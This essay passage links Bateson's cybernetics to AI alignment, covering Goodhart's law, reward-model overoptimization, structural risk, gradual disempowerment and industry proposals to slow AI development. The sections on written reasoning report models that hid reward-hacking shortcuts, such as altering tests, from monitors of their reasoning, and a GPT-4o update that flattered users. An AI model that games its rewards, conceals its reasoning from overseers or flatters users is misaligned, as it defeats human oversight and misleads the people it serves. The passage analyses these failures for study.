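Suchman is more convincing on this last point, and Winograd's own analogy supports her. His grandfather needed proper accounts partly because the Internal Revenue Service wanted them, so bookkeeping also lets people with power check up on others. An employee's record of broken promises may likewise reach the boss. The program's menu includes "Decline", but that doesn't make it any safer to refuse a superior. People often protect themselves with a vague answer such as "I'll see what I can do." In Bateson's terms that vagueness is flexibility, and a system that turns it into dated promises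 uses it up, although the Coordinator did allow free-form replies and promises to answer by a certain day. Flexibility for one person can also leave another uncertain, and a patient waiting for a drug is better off if the pharmacy has promised it by three o'clock. Suchman acknowledged that she had not studied people using the program, so her argument shows how it could become a tool of control, not how often it did.

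### What language models changed

Near the start of the 1986 book, Winograd and Flores say that nobody can construct a machine that exhibits intelligent behavior. As a claim about performance, this was wrong. The language models of 2026 converse on almost any subject, write and correct long programs, and can easily explain what is odd about the book's example of the water in the eggplant.

One of Winograd's own examples became a standard test. In his work on SHRDLU, he noted that in "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," the word "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated," it means the demonstrators. A reader can't tell which from grammar alone and has to know something about councils and protests. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs and named it after Winograd. The best program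 in a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, when guessing would have got nearly half. By 2019 a language model scored about 90 percent, and in 2023 several of the test's organizers published an article called *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

The prediction failed because the argument was missing a step. Winograd and Flores were right that programmers could not write down the whole background of ordinary life, and nobody ever did. But they inferred from this that a machine could not acquire it. Language models acquired much of it from huge quantities of text, through many small adjustments to their weights. Structural coupling describes this process rather well. The text triggers changes in the model without giving it explicit rules, and after enough repetition the model fits the ways people use words. The training text does not change in response, so the fit is one-sided, but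 it was enough to produce the behavior.

The design of The Coordinator rested on a similar assumption. In 1994 Winograd wrote that the programs people knew how to build could work only with fully worked-out categories, so users had to supply the labels. A language model can now use a month of earlier messages to identify "Noon?" as an invitation to lunch. This saves users work, but it removes the protection they had in The Coordinator, where the writer decided whether a message was a promise. Software that finds promises in everyone's mail makes that decision for the writer, who may not know about it, so Suchman's question about who defines the categories has become more important.

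The claim about commitment has held up much better. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's rules did not allow this. When he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Winograd and Flores would have expected this ruling, because on their view a program only conveys the commitments of the people behind it. A more capable chatbot would probably have given the right answer, but any promise it conveyed would still have been the airline's.

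Even so, this depends on institutions and could change. The law already treats companies as persons that can make contracts. If a legislature allowed an AI system to own money, make agreements and pay damages, the system could take on commitments, at least in the legal sense.

Commitment is also a poor test of understanding. Few people would hold a three-year-old to a promise about next month, but she understands the sentence "Your shoes are under the bed." Winograd and Flores could reply that adults are already teaching her to keep her word. That explains how she will become responsible, but she understands the sentence before then.

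Maturana's version of the claim is even harder to test, because he treated living itself as a process of cognition. A language model does not make its own chips or repair its own boundary, so it is not autopoietic and, by this standard, has no cognition of its own. This conclusion follows from the definition, so nothing a model does could count against it. Varela's example of the bacterium suggests a more interesting reason to doubt that models understand as people do. Sugar matters to the bacterium because it dies without food, whereas a model can write well about hunger although nothing it needs depends on what it writes.

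Winograd has also moved in this direction. "Machines of Caring Grace," his 2024 contribution to a *Boston Review* forum on AI, emphasized care, which people can give one another and machines can only imitate. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. On the Norwegian ward, a model that read the records could have reminded the nurses of the forgotten test, and the patient would have benefited just as much. If the model had missed the test too, the patient's family would have had to raise the matter with the nurses and the hospital.

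## How close the argument comes to Goodhart's law

The Coordinator kept a list of everything a worker had promised to do. If a manager ranked employees by the share of promises they kept, the employees would probably soon promise less, and the ranking would no longer show who worked well. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a useful guide once somebody uses it to steer people or machines. Bateson's argument against conscious purpose looks much like this law, though he made it several years before the law had a name. The likeness matters because researchers have tested Goodhart's law on AI systems far more carefully than anyone has tested Bateson's argument.

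### Money and burglars

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, stated the law at a conference in Sydney in 1975. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his conference paper, Goodhart (1984) calls Britain's experience with a new approach to controlling money, adopted in 1971, "troublesome and at times unhappy."

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's reprint of Goodhart's own recollections, describes how central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. Each bank chose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and those for the chosen measures had broken down worst. Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." He meant it as a throwaway line and had only limited evidence for it. He acknowledged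 that the oil shock and a property boom would have upset the figures anyway.

Britain's broad money measure, which counts bank deposits as well as cash, became a less reliable indicator of spending in 1973. At times that year, companies could borrow from one bank and deposit the money with another at a higher interest rate. Each such deposit added to the money supply although nobody had bought anything.

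The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law about social statistics at around the same time. Under Campbell's law, the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the number, and the more its use will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, some police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he had not committed. This improved the department's figures, but it gave the best deals to the burglars who confessed to the most crimes. The law's claim about distorting the process is closer to Bateson, who cared more about damage to the system than about bad data.

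### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ("regressional") | The highest scores are partly luck | A team picks basketball players by height alone |
| Range ("extremal") | Measure and goal agree only within the range people have observed | A wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it can handle |
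| Cause ("causal") | Someone acts on the measure, or on something linked to it, and breaks the connection with the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything |
| Gaming ("adversarial") | Other people pursue their own goals through the measure | In a story from colonial India, people bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones |

Noise is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a score is the true value plus random noise, and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and the same variance. If an item scores 4, nothing distinguishes the two parts of the score, so each contributes half on average and the expected true value is 2. More generally, for an item that scores $m$,

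$$\text{expected true value} = m \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of noise}}.$$

An item that scores 8 has an expected value of 4, so it falls further short of its score than a lower-scoring item does, but it is still the better choice. Noise of this kind makes a measure overstate value without making the measure harmful.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a measure ever higher depends on how common very large errors are. Doing so is at worst useless if they are rare enough, but can reduce the true value if they are more common.

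Suppose a test gives an item's exact true value 999 times in 1,000 and adds 10 points by mistake the other time. An item that scores 3 is almost certainly worth 3, but a score of 10 is almost certainly a mistake, and the item is worth about 0. Someone who tests 100 items and keeps the top scorer gets an average true value of about 2.3, but testing 1,000 lowers that to about 1.4 because the larger batch probably contains a mistake.

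### What Bateson described

Bateson held that purpose gives people a skewed sample of events, and he called the resulting error systematic. This is a more serious fault than noise, which he hardly discussed, because collecting more data averages out noise but does not correct a skew.

He described the problem of range well. According to the 1968 paper, a living system cancels the effects of small changes, but large ones can set off a runaway. People who have watched a system only under mild pressure have therefore seen it only while its feedback loops could still cancel the changes. The imaginary fishery failed in this way.

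Bateson's point about arcs is close to the causal form of Goodhart's law. Someone who sees that C leads to D, and so pushes on C, may not notice what else holds D in place. Bateson blamed such failures on ignorance of the circuit, but Manheim and Garrabrant give an example in which knowledge doesn't prevent the effect. A planner uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, but many windmills in one place slow the wind, even if the planner understands this perfectly. Understanding does let the planner allow for the effect, as the traffic forecaster did by announcing 640 cars.

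Bateson came close to describing gaming with his example of bootleggers, who had their own purposes and reacted to the law. But they weren't trying to look good on a measure, so Campbell's burglar is a better example of gaming.

Manheim and Garrabrant think the damage from optimizing a measure depends on how much power goes into it, which makes the problem especially serious for AI. Bateson made nearly the same claim when he wrote that technology had changed the power ratio between purpose and the environment.

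### Coming to depend on the intervention

Bateson's paper also describes a process that none of the four mechanisms covers. When something pushes on a living system, the variables that absorb the push have controls of their own, so the change spreads further. Eventually the whole system adjusts to the push and depends on it. Bateson counted this as a kind of learning, with addiction as a special case.

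Suppose a pill at first improves a person's sleep by 10 points, and each night the body cancels a fifth of the remaining benefit. After ten nights the benefit is down to about 1 point. If the person then stops taking the pill, the body's adjustment of about 9 points remains, so sleep is about 9 points worse than before the first pill. Someone who looked only at the first night and the night after stopping would think that the pill works and that the person badly needs it.

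Goodhart's law allows for adaptation. In his recollections, Goodhart wrote that the people under control change their behavior to meet a target, and that authorities want to show success and may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it. This is much like Bateson's guess that the police would come to favor Prohibition. But the law does not include harm from ending an intervention. A central bank that abandons a useless target is usually no worse off, whereas in Bateson's account abandoning the intervention does damage of its own.

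His own example shows that this damage need not be decisive. The United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, after thirteen years, even though bootleggers wanted to keep it.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

Norbert Wiener came closer than Bateson to the version of the problem that concerns AI researchers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) traces the concern to a 1960 article in which Wiener warned that people who give a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should make sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

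Language models are a good test case. Having people judge every answer during training is too expensive, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, using the score as a measure of the actual goal, which is what people prefer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of what happens when answers are optimized against a proxy for human judgment. They used one large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. When they optimized answers against the smaller models, the true score rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept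 rising.

The simplest method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the smaller model scored highest. The true score then followed

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. The distance depends only on $n$:

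$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the formula gives the following results.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. When they trained the language model itself, the true score also rose and then fell, but along a different curve.

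Ordinary noise cannot explain the fall, because under the noise formula a higher score always means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers outside the range of examples the reward model has seen. For instance, if longer answers were better in all those examples, the model may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

Two of their findings bear on Bateson's claim that technology makes the damage worse. Larger reward models, and those trained on more examples, held up better under optimization, so better measurement helped. Using a larger, more capable language model to produce the answers did not make the decline worse, although they tried only two sizes. They warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and that stronger ones might break the pattern. Their setup also leaves out any gap between the answers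 people choose and what those people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained models directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model.

A public example of that missing gap came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the ratings had weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check, which is almost exactly how Bateson described a runaway. When the company replaced GPT-4o in August, so many users objected that it quickly restored the model for subscribers. Some users had come to rely on it, which fits Bateson's account of dependence, though people also miss products simply because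 they were good.

### The penalty on written reasoning

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to catch reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks it.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, from 2025, found that reading a model's reasoning can catch far more shortcuts than watching its actions and outputs alone. Penalizing models whenever their reasoning revealed a shortcut improved their behavior under light optimization, but under heavier optimization they learned to keep their intentions out of the text and continued taking shortcuts.

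Google found the same effect in one of its training runs, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

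Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. If that figure reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 at the start there were later about 1,260, and those the model didn't mention in its reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. The penalty was probably responsible, because in a comparable run where it didn't take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

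This is a causal failure, like that of the teacher who changes the grades. Writing about a shortcut is a sign that the model is taking it, and the penalty acted on the writing. The model did not need to intend to hide anything, because training favored whatever avoided the penalty. The case also resembles Prohibition, which fell hardest on the visible part of the alcohol trade. Google's figures come from one small run that was not part of any released model, but they agree with OpenAI's experiment.

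Knowing about the danger has not been enough to avoid it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 percent of training episodes, and that this was at least the company's second such accident. Bateson's explanation, that people don't see the whole circuit, fits these accidents only partly. The company failed to keep track of how its training systems were connected, but the danger was already known.

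### Christiano's society of easy measures

In March 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, extended the problem to a whole society in an essay called "What Failure Looks Like." Half of the essay concerns goals that are easy to measure. A police department can quickly tell whether complaints have fallen, but not whether people are safer. Machine learning lets institutions try many more strategies, and it works best where results come quickly and are clear. Christiano therefore expected easily measured goals to gain influence relative to the goals they stand for.

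At first nearly everyone benefits. Later, companies find that manipulating customers raises profits more than serving them does, and the police reduce complaints by hiding their failures. People notice and improve the measures, which works until the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by thinking it through. Repairing it then also requires trial and error, which again needs something easy to measure. People gradually lose control without anyone making a single disastrous decision.

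Christiano's argument is closer to Bateson's than Goodhart's law is. The group at Burg Wartenstein had worried that deliberate attempts to correct purpose would repeat its faults, and Christiano gives a more definite reason why they might. He also makes the outcome depend on whether AI improves the pursuit of measurable goals faster than it improves people's ability to judge everything else. The larger reward models of Gao and colleagues are a small piece of evidence that judgment can improve too. The Gemini run suggests that it can also get worse, because the pressure damaged one of the best tools for seeing what a model was doing. The flattering version of GPT-4o fits the early stage of Christiano's account, when people still notice the fault and can fix it.

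### Better measures, milder optimization or less purpose

People who accept Goodhart's law can still pursue their goals by improving the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayes' rule to discount a score according to how noisy it is. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One item scores 4 on a test whose noise also has a variance of 1, and another scores 3 on a test with a noise variance of 0.25. Their expected values are 2 and $3/1.25 = 2.4$, so the item with the lower score is the better choice. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable but treats much of the rest as a design problem. Campbell wanted outsiders to check the numbers. He cited a school program in Texarkana that paid contractors for gains in test scores, where an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching pupils the answers.

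People can also optimize less hard. In the made-up test that is occasionally wrong by 10 points, keeping the top scorer out of 1,000 items gives an average true value of about 1.4. Picking at random from the top hundred gives about 1.7, because only about one of them has a wrong score. With only 100 items, picking at random from the top ten also gives about 1.7, but keeping the top scorer does better, at about 2.3.

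Another remedy is to collect fresh judgments during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the training into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final true score by an amount proportional to $\log k$. They had not tested this prediction, which assumes that their formula holds in every round. If it is right, a purposive controller would be improving its results by closing a feedback loop, which Bateson's argument gives little reason to expect.

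Bateson instead chose correctives, such as love and art, that he thought narrow purpose did not limit. He would probably have answered that people also choose the better measure to suit their purpose, and so leave out whatever seems irrelevant to the goal. The police figures count against this answer, since anyone who wants justice has a reason to care about false confessions. The case of the citrus growers supports it. Manheim and Garrabrant begin with a regulator who has a true goal and can only measure it imperfectly, whereas the growers had an adequate measure of a goal that was too narrow. Even if they had counted the red scale on their own trees without error, pyriproxyfen would still have harmed the neighbors' groves.

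A defender of Goodhart's law can add the neighbors' losses to the goal and measure those too. That is usually the best thing to do, but somebody has to care about the neighbors first, and better measurement doesn't make anyone care. Bateson's doubt about purpose is still right on this point. His broader claim, that pursuing goals is itself the fault, doesn't explain why better reward models and milder optimization help.

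It is also hard to know how mild the optimization should be. Gao and colleagues could see where the true score peaked only because they had built one. A company training a model for the public has no such score. It must decide when to stop by sampling people's opinions, which may be wrong in the same direction as the measure being optimized. Bateson's respect for systems that nobody fully understands is a reason to stop early, but it gives no estimate of how early.

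## How close the argument comes to structural accounts of AI risk

In most examples of Goodhart's law, somebody picked a poor target and could have picked a better one. Harm can also arise when many companies and governments each make a sensible choice and no single one could prevent the harm by choosing differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called this structural risk.

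At the time, analysts mostly divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as a forged video that disrupts an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to look further back, at how a technology changes everyone's incentives. Their example was Europe's railways in 1914. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables meant that countries had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. This may have helped turn a crisis into a world war, though historians still disagree about how much it mattered. To tell whether a danger is structural, one can ask whether it would have been much smaller if a single person had acted differently. If not, it may be more useful to study the conditions that made the harm likely than the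 event that triggered it.

AI could change incentives in this way without being used as a weapon. If it let one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might strike early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to retaliate. Incentives also affect how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an overly sensitive car would compare badly with competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

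People can still be at fault for an accident that has structural causes, though Rohin Shah, in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to imply that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. In the Uber case, pressure from competitors explains why the engineers didn't leave the brake on, but they could have done so. The car's backup driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

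### Companies that run without people

The AI researcher Andrew Critch developed the idea in a set of stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). Software learns to manage companies so well that firms with human managers fall behind. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction and robots, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people realize that the firms' goals don't include human survival, they depend on the firms too much to stop them, and farmland and drinking water run out.

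Critch retells the story with the details changed. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks keep up by automating themselves, but the ending is the same. Critch compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. One may wander off, and different people may lead, but the group still arrives. Changing the whole group's plan can be easier than stopping one person from going.

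Critch suggests that competition acts as a control loop that keeps such a process on course. A firm that pauses to consult people loses business, so its slower methods disappear from the market. In cybernetic terms, this is negative feedback that protects a runaway process, whereas Bateson had counted on negative feedback to restrain one.

An obvious objection to the story is that if each firm's software truly served its owners, they could ask it to spend some of the profits on clean water, and software that capable ought to warn them long before the water ran out. Critch answers that the owners would tell it to hurry. When a board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive finds that rivals have stopped holding such meetings, it stops too. Every board would prefer that all of them slow down, but they can't agree to do it.

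How serious this is depends on how much a firm gains by leaving people out. Suppose firms that consult people and firms that don't each start with half the market. If the first group grows by 9 percent a year and the second by 10 percent, the second will hold only 55 percent of the market after twenty years. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, it will hold 85 percent. Looking after people may cost a very rich economy little, which favors the smaller gap in growth rates, but waiting for people to approve decisions could slow a firm's growth much more if everything else moves at machine speed.

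### Institutions that need people

Critch's story is about companies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies and explain why institutions serve people in the first place. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these institutions on their side partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't function without human work and thought.
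3. If AI takes over the work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an institution already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble spreads between institutions. For example, a company that grows rich from AI can lobby for weaker laws.
6. If all of them drift in the same direction, people may lose the power to direct resources, and eventually even to feed themselves.

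The second step is the most original and important. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end the dependence on people that limits how far economies, governments and cultures can work against them. People in rich countries can easily buy coffee because growers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and customers have money mainly because they also do useful work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator can't mistreat all of them at once. A destructive ideology may spread, but it usually dies out if it ruins the people who hold it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that no earlier technology removed these limits, because earlier machines replaced people at particular tasks and left them other work.

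This is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has seen a society that didn't need people. As a partial substitute, they use rentier states, which live on oil or similar income instead of taxes, so their governments can listen less to citizens. But political scientists dispute whether oil makes countries less democratic. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. That suggests already strong institutions can outlast the dependence on citizens that helped create them, at least for a few generations.

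Retired people are another problem for the argument. They do little paid work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still rely on workers, who expect to retire one day. That reply is reasonable, so the example doesn't show how much influence votes would give people if governments didn't rely on workers.

People could also live on what they own, or on payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs. They think state payments would shift the burden rather than remove it, because a government that provides most people's income has power over them and no longer needs their taxes. Asking the state to protect culture raises the same objection, since the state would then decide what people may say.

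The hardest question is whether people would let this happen. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist will fall behind, and that companies will use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in this scenario is positive, so society moves toward disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people form movements, pass laws and change their minds, sometimes because of a forecast. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could upset societies before the technology does. That expectation resembles the radio station's traffic forecast, which keeps drivers off the bridge, though a frightening forecast can also make governments race harder to develop AI.

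Jedlička overstates the point slightly, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and give reasons to expect it to fail. But their conclusion depends on how strong the resistance would be, which they don't estimate. Their remedies include measuring AI's share of economic decisions, taxing its revenue, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They describe limits on AI's influence as mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

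### Mr. Smith's replacement

Bateson reached a similar idea through Mr. Smith, a director who is never quite as single-minded as his company expects. The company's ideal director would be what Bateson called "a pure, uncorrected consciousness." For Bateson, as for Kulveit and colleagues, an institution with narrow goals does less harm when the people in it bring their wider concerns to its decisions. Neither account depends on malice or a faulty machine, and both suggest that the institution could do more harm if something other than a person took Mr. Smith's place.

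An AI system that replaced a company director wouldn't necessarily take a narrower view than he did. Language models learn from an enormous range of human writing, and developers train many of them to refuse harmful requests, so one might raise an objection that a timid director would keep to himself. But the company can replace it with a more obedient version the same day. It also has no neighbors or children who would suffer from a bad decision, and it can't resign and talk to a newspaper.

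Bateson's idea of a power ratio also fits the newer argument, although Kulveit and colleagues compare the power of institutions with that of the people in them, rather than the power of human purpose with that of the natural environment. In Guddemi's terms, a government that needs neither taxes nor soldiers from its citizens can leave them to do nearly all of the adjusting.

The accounts disagree about how well institutions serve people today. Kulveit and colleagues think they do so fairly well but may stop. Bateson thought in 1968 that institutions were already wrecking the world, even though people held every position in them. The near-destruction of the northern cod stock supports his view, since ministers, scientists and fishermen all took part in the decisions that caused it. Human participation probably limits how far an institution can act against its own members, but it gives less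 protection to fish or to people elsewhere.

Bateson also had no account of machines with goals of their own. The closest he came was the croquet game in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which he described in the 1968 paper. Alice has to use a live flamingo as a mallet and a hedgehog as a ball. She can't plan a stroke, because the flamingo has its own purposes and neither of them understands the other. Bateson used the game to illustrate how people deal with nature. It also fits a tool that pursues something its user didn't intend, though he didn't develop it in that direction.

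Bateson did not forecast what machines would be able to do, and he offered correctives such as love and art instead of a program of laws. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted competing countries to agree on norms and ways to monitor them, and cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that cut production of the chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The treaty was a highly purposive policy, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

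### Influence or resemblance

Despite the similarities, the main texts show little sign that AI researchers got these ideas from Bateson. Neither Zwetsloot and Dafoe, nor Critch, nor Kulveit and colleagues mention Bateson, von Foerster or Holling. Critch credits sociologists, the organizational theorist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in tightly connected systems, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who asked in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" who keeps a system going when everyone hates it. These three works show that people could reach very similar conclusions without citing Bateson, though some in the field may have read him.

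Cybernetics may have influenced these accounts indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues recommend drawing on anthropology and systems ecology, which studies flows of energy and materials through whole ecosystems. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson attended the early Macy conferences and taught Howard Odum, one of the founders of systems ecology. Critch's "control loops" come from the same engineering tradition as Watt's governor. Norbert Wiener's influence is clearer, since AI researchers do cite his 1960 warning about giving machines the wrong purpose.

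Some cyberneticians have read AI researchers in return. Koering (2023), in *Exploring the Human-AI Nexus*, discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" and Max Tegmark's call for beneficial intelligence, and worries that algorithms will turn people into von Foerster's trivial machines, which always give the same output for the same input. The worry makes sense for someone who always follows the algorithms' recommendations. But Koering uses the term loosely and counts breathing as a trivial function, although breathing rate depends on the body's state and recent events.

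Koering also describes a 2019 talk in which the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff traced how people give up their agency to algorithms in exchange for convenience. His account is close to gradual disempowerment and came six years before the paper of that name. Krippendorff thought that calling algorithms intelligent made the problem worse by degrading human intelligence. Kulveit and colleagues think the danger comes from machines that really are better than people at most work. If they are right, Krippendorff's advice to be more critical of claims that algorithms are intelligent wouldn't prevent it.

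### Slowing down from inside

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a public statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is a structural diagnosis from people in a position to know. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting a common pace. The appeal offers a test of whether participants in an escalating system can restrain it.

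Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in September and went further in November. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals tend to copy a company's safety practice if recruits say they joined because of it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

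The essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve the next one. Meanwhile Anthropic would wait 14 days, as an experiment, and it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.)

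Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of these steps for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Step | Projected delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automatic, and 4 weeks before nearly all office work is |
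| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

The training delay adds so little time because the rest of the research continues. Lifland thinks 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but even double that would be less than a week. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that the shorter wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their result does not independently support Lifland's.

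Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and simple arithmetic shows how far the comparison holds. Suppose AI's capability $A$ grows in proportion to the capability of the best model that researchers may use, which is $w$ days old:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = r\,A(t - w).$$

Steady growth at a rate $s$ must then satisfy

$$s = r\,e^{-sw}.$$

A 60-day wait lengthens capability's doubling time from 240 days to about 279, or from 40 days to about 72. A fixed wait therefore slows a fast loop proportionally more than a slow one, which is useful in a brake. But the equation has a positive solution for every $w$, so growth continues however long the wait is, whereas an operator can push a control rod in far enough to stop a reaction.

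Some critics think AI companies should slow down more than Dario Amodei has offered to. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming only if China were determined to race regardless. Both objections are about the size of the slowdown, and they don't show that a company can't slow down alone.

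Others distrust the motive. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked on the same day for strict limits. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to control them for their own benefit. In September, Sacks had already suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic over AI safety was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The suspicion doesn't come only from opponents of regulation. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

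The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they could protect the leaders. The waiting period would mainly slow whoever had the strongest new model, while a rival slightly behind could continue as before. Investors didn't seem to expect Anthropic's own version to hurt the company much. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, noted that its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, though one morning's prices are weak evidence.

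A self-interested motive wouldn't make the rules useless. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that both bootleggers and Baptists supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays, and that regulation often succeeds when one group wants it for moral reasons and another profits from it. The test of a rule is whether it works, and someone other than the companies would have to check that.

In Bateson's terms, a company that delays a model makes a move that leaves its rivals' incentives as they were, while a law that binds all of them changes the settings. The signatories and Amodei both asked for changes to the settings, so they saw more of the loop than Bateson thought purposive people usually do, but they couldn't make those changes themselves. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither the president nor Congress was in a hurry to act. The White House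 has since endorsed the idea of independent evaluators inside AI companies and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. By early December, though, no American law required a company to wait before using a new model to build the next one.
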